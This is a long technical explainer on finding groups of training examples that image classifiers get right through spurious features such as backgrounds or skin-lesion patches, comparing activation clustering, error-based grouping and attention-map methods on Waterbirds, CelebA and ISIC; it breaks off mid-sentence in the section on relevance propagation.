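# Grouping training examples by a model's reliance on spurious features, using its internal representations

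## Spurious features, groups of examples, and the steps of the task

Some machine learning methods group training examples by a model's reliance on spurious features. They find the examples that a classifier gets right for the wrong reason, so that someone can repair the data or the model. A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define the class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives examples from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Most of its butterfly pictures also show flowers, and most of its pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding the catch. A network can score well on both classes by recognising the flowers and the fisherman. Similarly, networks trained to detect pneumonia relied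 on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-ray scans.

### Waterbirds

The usual test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset whose makers chose the background as the spurious feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird", and all other species "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The table gives the group sizes listed in *SLIM* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2024), and adds each group's share of the training set and the result of a rule that uses only the background.

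| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | right |

The bird is the core feature here, a property that defines the class, and the background is the spurious feature. The task determines these roles, and Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results when they trained networks to name the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. A group is the set of examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature. A minority group is one whose examples don't have the usual pairing of class and spurious feature, so it is small. Waterbirds has two minority groups. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness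 to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) identifies the same two kinds of example as those harmed by a spurious feature: members of the class that lack it (waterbirds on land) and members of the other class that have it (landbirds on water).

### Why ordinary training uses the background

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a network's weights to make the average loss on the training set as small as possible, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. The average splits up by group:

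$$L = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} L_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$, $n$ is the total, and $L_g$ is the average loss within the group. In Waterbirds, the two majority groups have 95% of the weight, and the background predicts the label correctly in both. There are about nineteen waterbirds on water for every waterbird on land, so far more waterbird examples push the network toward relying on the background than away from it.

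The background is also easier to learn. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe this as simplicity bias, meaning that when several cues predict the label, networks trained on average loss tend to learn the ones that are simple to fit, such as background textures, colour casts or watermarks. The results of Sagawa and colleagues fit that account. After one pass through the training data, their network behaved almost exactly like the background-only rule, with 93.8% average accuracy on test images but only 6.7% on the worst group.

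Longer training hides the problem without fixing it. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including those in minority groups. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. A large network can memorise 56 particular waterbirds on land without learning what makes them waterbirds, which eliminates the training errors that would have revealed the problem.

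### Why average accuracy hides it

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set. If accuracy on them falls from 100% to 60%, average accuracy weighted by the training proportions falls by less than half a percentage point. Testing on held-out data usually doesn't reveal the problem either, because validation and test sets tend to share the spurious correlation that the network learned, as Delzer and Bender point out.

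Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting each class evenly between the two backgrounds in their validation and test sets. They caution that a validation set in a typical application would be as skewed as the training data. A skewed validation set of the same size would hold about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, so a single mistake would change the accuracy on that group by about 7 percentage points.

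The standard measure is therefore worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst:

$$\text{Acc}_{w} = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{|g|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The sum counts the examples in group $g$ whose predicted class $f(x_i)$ equals the label $y_i$. Dividing by the group's size gives the group's accuracy, and the minimum is the lowest accuracy of any group. On the training set, the background-only rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

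Worst-group accuracy is only informative if the groups are well defined and correctly labeled. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) shows Waterbirds images labeled "water" in which heavy vegetation or sand dominates the scene. Groups can also be too coarse. In one experiment, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) keeps the four Waterbirds groups but shifts the mix of species within a minority group. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing methods compared. Researchers still use Waterbirds as a benchmark, but a gap of a point or two between methods on it probably means little.

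### CelebA and ISIC

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Of the 162,770 training images, only 1,387 show blond men, while 22,880 show blond women. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

The ISIC (International Skin Imaging Collaboration) dataset contains photographs of skin lesions labelled benign or malignant. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh et al., 2019) uses 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images from it. Coloured patches appear in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones, and the paper's network learned to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The most dangerous group, malignant lesions beside a patch, has no examples, so a test set drawn from the same images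 cannot show how a network handles it.

### Why group labels are usually missing

Waterbirds has group labels because its makers chose the background of every image, and CelebA has them because each photograph is annotated with 40 attributes. Most datasets are not built or annotated in these ways.

Labelling groups is difficult partly because the spurious correlations in a real dataset may not be known beforehand, as *ExMap* (2024), a method that infers groups from a trained network, notes. People can label a feature such as the coloured patches only after someone suspects it. Knowing about one spurious feature may not be enough either. The image dataset UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and an object that appears alongside the car. In the *ExMap* experiments, ordinary training lost 8.2 points of accuracy when only the background was unusual and 14.2 points when only the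 object was. Retraining to correct for the background alone cut the first loss to 0.3 points but raised the second to 29.2.

Labelling the groups also takes labour. Group DRO, which trains to minimise the loss of the worst-off group, needs a group label on every training example. Last-layer retraining, which refits only the network's final layer on balanced data, needs group labels on a validation set. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that in medicine this work often falls to specialists. Delzer and Bender (2026) still find that such labels are rarely available in practice, which is why there is interest in inferring the groups from the model.

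### Containing a feature and relying on it

An image may contain a spurious feature without the model relying on it, because reliance depends on the particular model as well as the image. For example, the group of waterbirds on water might include a picture of a pelican that fills the frame and another of a small grebe on a wide lake. A model might recognise the first from the pelican's bill and the second from the lake. Replacing the water with forest would then change only the second prediction.

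In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) directly measured how much a trained classifier relied on the patches in ISIC images. They replaced the patches in benign test images with computer-generated skin, pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, and ran each image through the classifier before and after the change. The change in predicted probability measures how much the classifier depended on the patch in that image, and the average over all images measures its overall reliance. The classifier partly based its benign predictions on the patches, and adding patches to malignant images significantly increased misdiagnoses. The test is convincing, but it requires already knowing the feature and being able to add it to images and remove it.

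A network's internals can stand in for that knowledge. However, the activations, the numbers a layer outputs for one example, show what information the network has encoded, whether or not it uses that information. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal Waterbirds test images and 93.7% when the birds were on plain grey. For a network trained without any minority examples, the same figure rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had evidently encoded the bird, but the background had more influence on their predictions.

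That result calls for caution because *ExMap* reports nearly the opposite for what looks like the same test. When the background was removed, the average accuracy of an ordinarily trained network fell from 98.1% to 44.2%. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. Blanking out part of an image is also an unreliable test, because a network may treat the blank area as evidence for one of the classes, as Kirichenko and colleagues themselves note about another dataset.

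Their other experiment, which avoids the problem, uses Dominoes, images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture, which defines the class, in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network ignored the bottom one and scored 0% on the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a new linear classifier to the same network's activations, using data balanced across groups. This classifier identified the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed a digit or a garment. For cars and trucks, it reached that accuracy only if the halves disagreed in at least a few of the network's training images.

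*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that refitting the last layer gave similar performance whether the features came from ordinary training or from Group DRO, so most of Group DRO's advantage came from how the last layer weighted the features. Two networks can therefore represent the bird about equally well and still differ greatly in how much they rely on the background. However, *Freeze then Train* (2022) reports that ordinary training learns core features well only when they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. Otherwise, it can leave the network with worse features than it had after pretraining.

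Clusters of raw activations may put all the water scenes together, whether or not the water affected the predictions. A grouping meant to track reliance has to take the prediction into account, which attention maps and relevance maps both do. An attention map marks the image regions that drove a prediction. It is computed after training and is unrelated to the attention weights inside a transformer. A relevance map divides a prediction among pixels or neurons by passing it backwards through the network. Pahde and colleagues also note that relevance scores are tied directly to the model's output, while activations are not. Xuan and colleagues found that neighbouring images in ordinary feature space had similar content, but that the network had often attended to different things in them.

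The best way to group examples depends on the purpose. Balancing a dataset requires grouping them by whether the spurious feature is present, because a waterbird on land belongs to the minority group however the network processes the image. For discovering a spurious feature that nobody has named, grouping by reliance works better, because an image can contain many incidental properties that the network ignores.

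### The steps

Most of the methods for doing this were developed on image classifiers between 2019 and 2024, and they follow the same basic steps. Pahde and colleagues use a four-step version called Reveal2Revise, which consists of revealing the bias, modeling it, revising the network, and evaluating it again. There are five steps if grouping the examples is counted separately.

1. Extract a representation. Run every example through the reference model, the ordinarily trained and possibly biased network, and save its activations, attention maps or relevance maps.
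2. Form groups. Cluster the representations, usually after reducing them to fewer dimensions, so that examples the network registers or handles alike end up together.
3. Decide which groups reflect a spurious feature. A cluster may just as well reflect a species, a camera angle or nothing in particular, and the algorithm cannot tell these apart.
4. Act on the groups. Use them as pseudo-group labels, meaning group labels inferred from the model instead of given by a person, and then retrain the network, rebalance the data or collect more of what is scarce.
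5. Check the result. Measure worst-group accuracy on examples whose true groups someone has established independently, because accuracy on the inferred groups can look good when the groups themselves are wrong.

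## Grouping by activations and by errors

The simplest representation to extract is the activations of the penultimate layer, the one just before the output. In most image classifiers the output layer is linear, so each class score is a weighted sum of these activations. Anything in an image that affects the prediction therefore does so through them.

Extracting the activations takes one pass through the training set, with the reference model's weights fixed and dropout and random cropping switched off so that an image always gives the same numbers. For each image, the vector that enters the output layer is saved with the image's label. In ResNet-50, the network used in most of the experiments below, this vector has 2,048 entries. The Waterbirds training set becomes a table of 4,795 rows and 2,048 columns, which takes up about 40 megabytes.

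### GEORGE

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) explains why groups should be distinguishable in these activations. If two groups within a class had the same distribution of activations, the network would be equally accurate on both, because its prediction depends only on the activations. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ, and the larger the gap, the easier the groups are to separate.

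The GEORGE method starts with a network trained in the ordinary way and clusters its penultimate-layer activations separately for each class. It then trains a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as pseudo-group labels. It chooses the number of clusters automatically and selects the final network by accuracy on the worst cluster, so it needs no group labels at any stage.

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3% on CelebA, so the clusters gave only about a quarter of the gain that the true groups did. *ExMap*, which clusters relevance maps instead, reports higher figures than GEORGE on both datasets. The cluster that best matched waterbirds on land contained 91% of the 56 such images in the training set, but these images made up only 19% of the cluster. About 51 of them were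 mixed with some 217 images of waterbirds on water.

An appendix to the paper changes what these results are evidence for. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues did not cluster all the activations. They reduced each vector to a single number, its component at right angles to the decision boundary:

$$s(x) = \frac{(w_1 - w_0)^\top h(x)}{\lVert w_1 - w_0 \rVert}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector, and $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the output weights for the two classes. The number measures how strongly the network favours one class over the other. The paper acknowledges that clustering this number is nearly the same as picking out the examples that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. GEORGE's results on the two standard benchmarks are therefore better evidence about grouping by errors than about grouping by activations.

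The skin-lesion dataset ISIC is a better test because GEORGE clustered a two-dimensional summary of all the activations there. Benign images with and without a coloured patch fell into different clusters more than 99% of the time. In 70% of runs, the images without a patch split again. At least 77% of the images in one of the resulting clusters showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster, although nobody had given the network this information. Retraining on the clusters didn't help, but neither did retraining on the true patch labels, which suggests that lesions without a patch are simply harder to classify.

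### What the clusters follow

In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) measured how closely clusters of activations match a spurious feature. They ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the penultimate-layer activations of a CelebA network trained to recognise blond hair. To compute purity, they assigned each cluster its most common label and counted the images in the cluster with that label.

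| Number of clusters | Purity by gender | Purity by hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| 8 | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| 16 | 97.8% | 97.0% |

The columns differ by less than a percentage point, but the comparison understates how closely the clusters track gender. About 85% of CelebA training images show hair that isn't blond, so purity by hair colour could hardly fall below 85%. The floor for gender is only 58%. Clusters that followed hair colour alone would score 58%, because women outnumber men among both blond and non-blond people. The clusters must therefore separate men from women among the people who aren't blond, although the network was trained without gender labels.

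Clusters can have high purity without isolating the smallest group. With eight clusters, 2.7% of images are in a cluster dominated by the other gender. In the full training set, that would be about 4,400 images, three times the number of blond men.

Le and colleagues look for minority examples by comparing the clusters with the class labels. If at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, they treat its members from other classes as probable minority examples, such as a blond man in a cluster of mostly dark-haired men. They add examples drawn evenly from the other clusters to make a small balanced dataset, and use it to prune about half of the network's weights. The pruning objective pulls together examples of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart examples from the same cluster.

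Without any group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds. Refitting only the last layer on the same balanced dataset reached 67.7% on CelebA, so more than half of the gain there came from the pruning and the fine-tuning after it. With fewer than eight clusters on CelebA, the method's results were low and unstable.

These clusters do not show that the network relies on the features that separate them. In ISIC, the images with patches often split further by patch colour. No malignant image has a patch, so distinguishing the colours cannot help the network classify lesions, yet its activations differ by colour.

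Results on CelebA are stronger evidence that clusters can reflect the presence of a feature rather than a model's reliance on it. Sohoni and colleagues also clustered activations from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection. Among people who weren't blond, those clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy. BiT was never trained to predict hair colour, so it can't be using gender to do so.

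That is enough for balancing a dataset. GEORGE with BiT clusters reached 87.3% on CelebA, close to the 89.3% reached with true labels, but switching to BiT clusters made the results worse on the other three datasets. General-purpose activations evidently capture gender well and other groupings less well.

### Distance from the class average

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) group examples without a clustering algorithm. They average the activations of each class to get its centroid. Examples nearer to another class's centroid than to their own class's form the presumed minority group.

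A simplified model shows when this works. Suppose each example has a core coordinate $y$, equal to its class ($+1$ or $-1$), and a spurious coordinate $Ba$, where $a$ is also $+1$ or $-1$ and $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core one. If a share $\rho$ of examples have $a = y$, the centroid of class $y$ is at $(2\rho-1)By$ on the spurious axis and at $y$ on the core axis. An example then lies nearer to its own centroid when

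$$1 + (2\rho - 1)B^2\,a\,y > 0$$

Majority examples, with $ay = 1$, always satisfy this. Minority examples, with $ay = -1$, fail it when $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$, and the method finds them only in that case. In Waterbirds, where the correlation is 95%, $B$ has to exceed about 1.05, so the spurious feature only has to be slightly stronger than the core one. At a correlation of 75%, $B$ has to exceed 1.41. The paper lists weak biases as a limitation.

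After splitting each class into two groups, Li and colleagues average the groups' centroids with equal weight, which cancels the spurious coordinate. They learn a scaling of each activation that moves examples towards this neutral point, then fit a new classifier, sampling equally from both groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA. The grouping matters, since random groups gave only 74.0% on Waterbirds.

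The Waterbirds result is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the transformation was fitted to validation images that are already balanced between backgrounds within each class. Le and colleagues cite a result of 92.6% from refitting the last layer on class-balanced validation images, with no grouping. The gain on CelebA is more convincing, because CelebA's validation set is as skewed as its training set.

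Assigning each example to its nearest centroid is a crude way to classify, and the presumed minority examples are the ones it misclassifies. The method is therefore much like grouping examples by the network's own errors.

### Errors as the signal

A network that predicts from the background gets minority examples wrong, so its mistakes should identify them. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tested when this holds, using coloured versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In 99% of the training images, the colour matched the digit. A network trained to name the digit was 50.3% accurate on test images without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the colour instead, the correlation barely reduced accuracy (99.97%, compared with 100%).

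The correlation was harmful only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the core one. Then the loss on majority examples quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on minority examples rose at first and fell later. When the spurious feature was harder to learn, the two loss curves were almost the same, so errors would not have helped identify the groups.

Learning from Failure uses this difference by training two networks side by side. The loss for the first network multiplies each example's usual gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct label. With $q = 0.5$, an example at $p = 0.9$ keeps 95% of its gradient and one at $p = 0.1$ keeps 32%. The network therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy and becomes more biased. The second network weights each example by

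$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the losses of the biased and the second network. Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.07. If the biased network gives it 0.1, the weight is 0.77. This amounts to a soft grouping. With 99.5% of the training images following the correlation, it raised accuracy on unbiased coloured digits from 35.3% to 63.4%.

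*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) splits the training examples into those that a network misclassifies after a limited number of training passes and those it classifies correctly. A second network is then trained on the misclassified examples many more times than on the rest. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7%.

### What share of the errors are minority examples

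Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive the expected share. Let $\rho$ be the proportion of examples that follow the correlation, and suppose the network's prediction matches the spurious feature with probability $1-\epsilon$. The network is wrong on a majority example when its prediction departs from the spurious feature, which has probability $\epsilon$. It is wrong on a minority example when its prediction matches the spurious feature, which has probability $1-\epsilon$. By Bayes' rule,

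$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For Waterbirds, they use $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$. Majority errors make up $0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.019$ of the training set and minority errors $0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.049$, so minority examples make up $0.049 / (0.019 + 0.049) \approx 72\%$ of the errors, about 14 times their 5% share of the whole dataset.

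The share is sensitive to both numbers. If $\epsilon$ rises to 0.05, it falls to 50%. If $\epsilon$ stays at 0.02 but 99% of examples follow the correlation, it falls to 33%, because there are fewer minority examples while the rate of ordinary mistakes stays the same.

We can check this on Waterbirds, where Liu and colleagues measured how much more common each group is among the errors than in the training set. The last column of the table below converts those ratios into approximate counts.

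| Group | Training images | Errors expected from the formula | Errors implied by the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 70 | 4 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 180 | 69 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 55 | 49 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 21 | 136 |
| Minority share of errors | | 72% | 46% |

More than half of the actual errors were waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance: only 23% of the training images are waterbirds, so the network tends to predict "landbird" whatever the background. This tendency also explains why it classified most landbirds on water correctly. The formula treats the two classes alike, so it predicts neither effect.

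More than half of the examples in the error set were not minority examples. This makes the set unreliable for identifying minority examples, but it did not harm the method. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points, because the second network also benefited from seeing more of the rare class.

### When errors stop working

A network that memorises every training image, as the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues eventually did, leaves no errors to group. Partial memorisation also makes errors less useful for finding minority examples. If the network in the 72% example memorised nine in ten of the minority examples it had been getting wrong, and its other errors stayed the same, the minority share of its errors would drop to about 20%.

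The usual remedy is to stop training early. Liu and colleagues got good results on Waterbirds by stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the training data, and worse results with fewer or more. They chose the settings using group labels on the validation set. When they chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Group labels for a tenth of the validation set, 119 images, were enough to restore the full result, but someone still has to know which groups to label. Early stopping also requires control over training or access to saved checkpoints. Someone who has only the finished network can still cluster its activations, but may find no training errors to group by.

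Grouping by errors also works poorly when the minority examples are easy to classify. In one benchmark of handwritten digits, the minority group is the digit 8, reduced to 5% of its normal frequency. Ordinary training reaches a worst-group accuracy of 93.9% on this benchmark, so many of the 8s are never misclassified.

### Neural classification trees

Garg and colleagues build the error-based split into the network. Their neural classification tree starts with one output per class and trains briefly, for a single pass on Waterbirds. Each class is then split into an "easy" branch, for the training examples the network got right, and a "hard" branch, for those it got wrong. The network trains again with these branches as labels, so it now has four outputs instead of two. This process can repeat, and the experiments use up to three rounds. A new image is assigned to the branch with the highest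 score, which gives a predicted class and an estimated group.

After one split, the branches captured these shares of each group, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Minority or harder group | Share in its hard branch | Majority or easier group | Share in its easy branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 82.2% | Landbird on land | 92.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 74.4% | Waterbird on water | 89.5% |
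| CelebA | Blond man | 73.3% | Blond woman | 74.2% |
| ISIC | Benign without patch | 47.3% | Benign with patch | 99.7% |

These capture rates don't directly measure purity. In the training proportions of Waterbirds, 82.2% of landbirds on water is about 151 images, and the 7.7% of landbirds on land that are not assigned to their easy branch is about 269. If most of those 269 are in the hard branch, they outnumber the minority images there.

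The tree reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without group labels, well above GEORGE on both. On the digit benchmark with few 8s, it did no better than ordinary training (93.7% against 93.9%), as the weak error signal there would suggest.

### Strengthening the bias first

To keep a network from memorising minority examples, *FACTS*, by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, uses very heavy weight decay instead of early stopping. Weight decay penalises large weights, and when it is this heavy the network can fit only a simple rule. If the simplest rule available is the spurious one, majority and minority examples of the same class end up far apart.

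They choose the strength of the penalty without group labels. For each setting, they take the network at its peak training accuracy and measure how much the probability of the correct label varies within each class. High variance suggests that the network is confidently right on some examples in the class and confidently wrong on others. On a version of NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts, the variance peaked at a weight decay of 1.0, where it was more than twice as high as at 0.0001. At that setting, training accuracy differed by 23 percentage points between majority and minority examples, compared with 0.1 points for an ordinarily trained network.

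FACTS then fits a separate mixture model to each class, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Its inputs are the biased network's output scores and embeddings from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. The CLIP embeddings help keep each cluster visually coherent. FACTS ranks the clusters from lowest to highest accuracy, and a person looks at the ten most typical images in each.

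On Waterbirds and CelebA, FACTS did no better than Domino, an earlier method that clusters without amplifying the bias. Both had near-perfect precision in the top ten images. On NICO++, which is harder because each of its six classes has five minority groups, FACTS reached a precision of 0.62 and Domino 0.27. Most of the benefit came from the biased network, since its scores alone gave 0.58 and the CLIP embeddings alone 0.38. Ten good examples are enough for a person to recognise a group such as birds on water, but they don't label every image in the group, and on average the best-matching cluster contained only about a third of each minority group.

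The method assumes that each image has at most one spurious feature, and it doesn't separate minority examples from mislabelled ones. The amplified network also differs from the reference model. A low score from the amplified network suggests that an image goes against the correlation, which helps to find minority groups, but the reference model may still classify that image correctly by recognising the bird.

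## Extracting representations of what the model attends to

Attention maps and relevance maps can help show how the reference model reached a particular correct answer, which grouping by errors can't do. They are also available when a network makes no training errors.

### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, small grids of numbers that show how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature maps, one per channel, each a 7-by-7 grid for a 224-by-224-pixel image. Grad-CAM combines these grids into one map of the regions that raised the score of a chosen class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) recommends the last convolutional layer because its patterns often correspond to recognisable object parts and its grids still show where those parts are.

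The method first measures how sensitive the class score $y_c$ is to each feature map $F^k$, by averaging the gradient over the $Z$ positions in the grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$A = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because those regions usually belong to other classes. The computation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image, whereas covering up parts of the image in turn typically takes at least ten times as much computation.

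The map depends on the chosen class. When the network misclassifies an image, the map for the predicted class shows what led to the mistake, while the map for the correct class shows the evidence for the right answer. The predicted class is the natural choice for grouping examples by reliance.

The map is also coarse, since each cell in its 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well such maps locate objects by drawing a box around the largest highlighted region in ImageNet photographs. VGG-16 classified 69.6% of the images correctly, and both the class and the box were right in 43.5%. The box matched the object in about 62% of the correctly classified images. An accurate map can still fail this test, because a network may recognise a dog from its face alone, and the map would then highlight only the face.

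### SLIM's attention space

SLIM, the method of Xuan and colleagues, uses Grad-CAM to build a space in which nearby images have similar content and similar attention maps. It has four steps:

1. Run each image through the reference model and save the feature maps $F$.
2. Compute the Grad-CAM map $A$ for the same image.
3. Multiply $F$ by $A$ position by position. The result, $F_A$, contains the attention-weighted features, in which activations from highlighted regions count for more.
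4. Project $F_A$ to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.

SLIM also has to represent the surroundings to distinguish a bird on a lake from the same bird in a forest. It does so by weighting $F$ by the inverse map $\bar{A}$, which is high where $A$ is low. If $A$ highlights the bird, $F_{\bar{A}}$ mostly describes the background.

### What the map adds to the activations

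The activations that enter ResNet-50's output layer are the averages of its feature maps over all positions. Leaving out the constant term, the score of class $c$ is

$$y_c = \sum_k w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} F^k_{ij}$$

where $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to the class. The gradient of this score is $w_k^c / Z$ at every position, so the Grad-CAM weight $\alpha_k^c$ is simply the class weight divided by a constant. Normalising the map removes the constant. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM reduces here to class activation mapping, an older method that reads the class weights directly.

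The map $A$ therefore comes entirely from $F$ and the class weights. Multiplying $F$ by $A$ adds information about how the classifier uses the features, but no new information about the image. If the last convolutional layer doesn't encode a small patch in the corner, no weighting of that layer can recover it.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels on a 2-by-2 grid, each written as a list of its values at the four positions. The bird channel is (4, 0, 0, 0) and the water channel is (0, 2, 2, 2), so the bird is in one corner and water fills the rest. The plain averages are 1 for the bird and 1.5 for the water, and they don't depend on the class weights.

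Now consider two networks with these same feature maps. The first relies on water, with class weights of 0.2 for the bird channel and 1 for the water channel. Its map is (0.8, 2, 2, 2), and normalising this to sum to one gives (0.118, 0.294, 0.294, 0.294). Multiplying each channel by the normalised map and summing over positions gives 4 × 0.118 = 0.47 for the bird and 3 × 2 × 0.294 = 1.76 for the water. The second network relies on the bird and has the two weights swapped.

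| Representation | Bird channel | Water channel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, either network | 1 | 1.5 |
| $F_A$, network that relies on water | 0.47 | 1.76 |
| $F_A$, network that relies on the bird | 3.08 | 0.46 |
| $F_{\bar{A}}$, network that relies on water | 4 | 0 |
| $F_{\bar{A}}$, network that relies on the bird | 0 | 2 |

Plain averages can't distinguish the two networks, but the attention-weighted features can. The last two rows use inverse weights, computed by scaling the attention map to a maximum of one, subtracting it from one and normalising the result. These weights are meant to isolate the surroundings, and they do so for the network that relies on the bird. For the network that relies on the water, they isolate the bird, which is the core feature. SLIM avoids this by first discarding images in which the attention is judged wrong, based on a small number of human labels.

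$F_A$ is usually computed for all images with a single reference model, whose class weights are fixed. Differences in $F_A$ between images then reflect which patterns appear, how strongly they appear, and where they lie relative to the patterns the classifier uses.

The dependence on location can also mislead. If the bird moves into the water, so that its channel becomes (0, 4, 0, 0), and the weights are still those of the network that relies on water, the plain averages and the class score stay the same. The bird therefore contributes no more to the prediction than before, but its entry in $F_A$ rises from 0.47 to 1.65 because the water gives its new location a high attention weight. Attention weighting boosts every feature present in a highlighted location, including features that the classifier hardly uses.

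### Do neighbours share attention patterns?

Xuan and colleagues compared the attention space with the plain feature space on Waterbirds. They clustered each space with k-means and measured how similar the images' attention maps and features were within each cluster. Attention maps were much more similar within clusters of the attention space than within clusters of the feature space, and the features remained fairly consistent too. The similarity of the attention maps increased with the number of clusters up to about 120, or roughly 40 training images per cluster, and then leveled off.

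Xuan and colleagues also picked random images from Waterbirds and CelebA and looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each in the attention space and in the plain feature space. They found that the network's attention was coherent among neighbours only in the attention space. This matters because SLIM copies a person's judgement about one image to the images around it.

The test is partly circular, since the same Grad-CAM maps are used to build the space and to judge it. It establishes that the information in the maps survives the multiplication and the projection to two dimensions, but it does not establish that neighbours rely on the same features. A more independent test would replace the background in neighbouring images and check whether the model's predictions change by similar amounts, much as Nauta and colleagues did with the skin patches.

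The surroundings space also gives plausible groups. On Waterbirds, neighbours in it shared particular backgrounds, such as ocean or forest. On CelebA, with hair down-weighted, one set of neighbours consisted of people wearing glasses and another of white people. The benchmark treats gender as the spurious attribute, so these groups show that inverse weighting can find properties nobody was looking for, though someone still has to test whether those properties affect the predictions.

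Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the approach misses spurious features without a location, such as colour and lighting. If every malignant lesion in a dataset has a bluish tint, the tint covers the lesion too, so a map that highlights the lesion looks correct even if the model relies on the tint.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, can separate features that share a location. It starts with the score of one class and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, every unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which uses these scores to look for spurious features in large datasets, gives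 the rule in this form:

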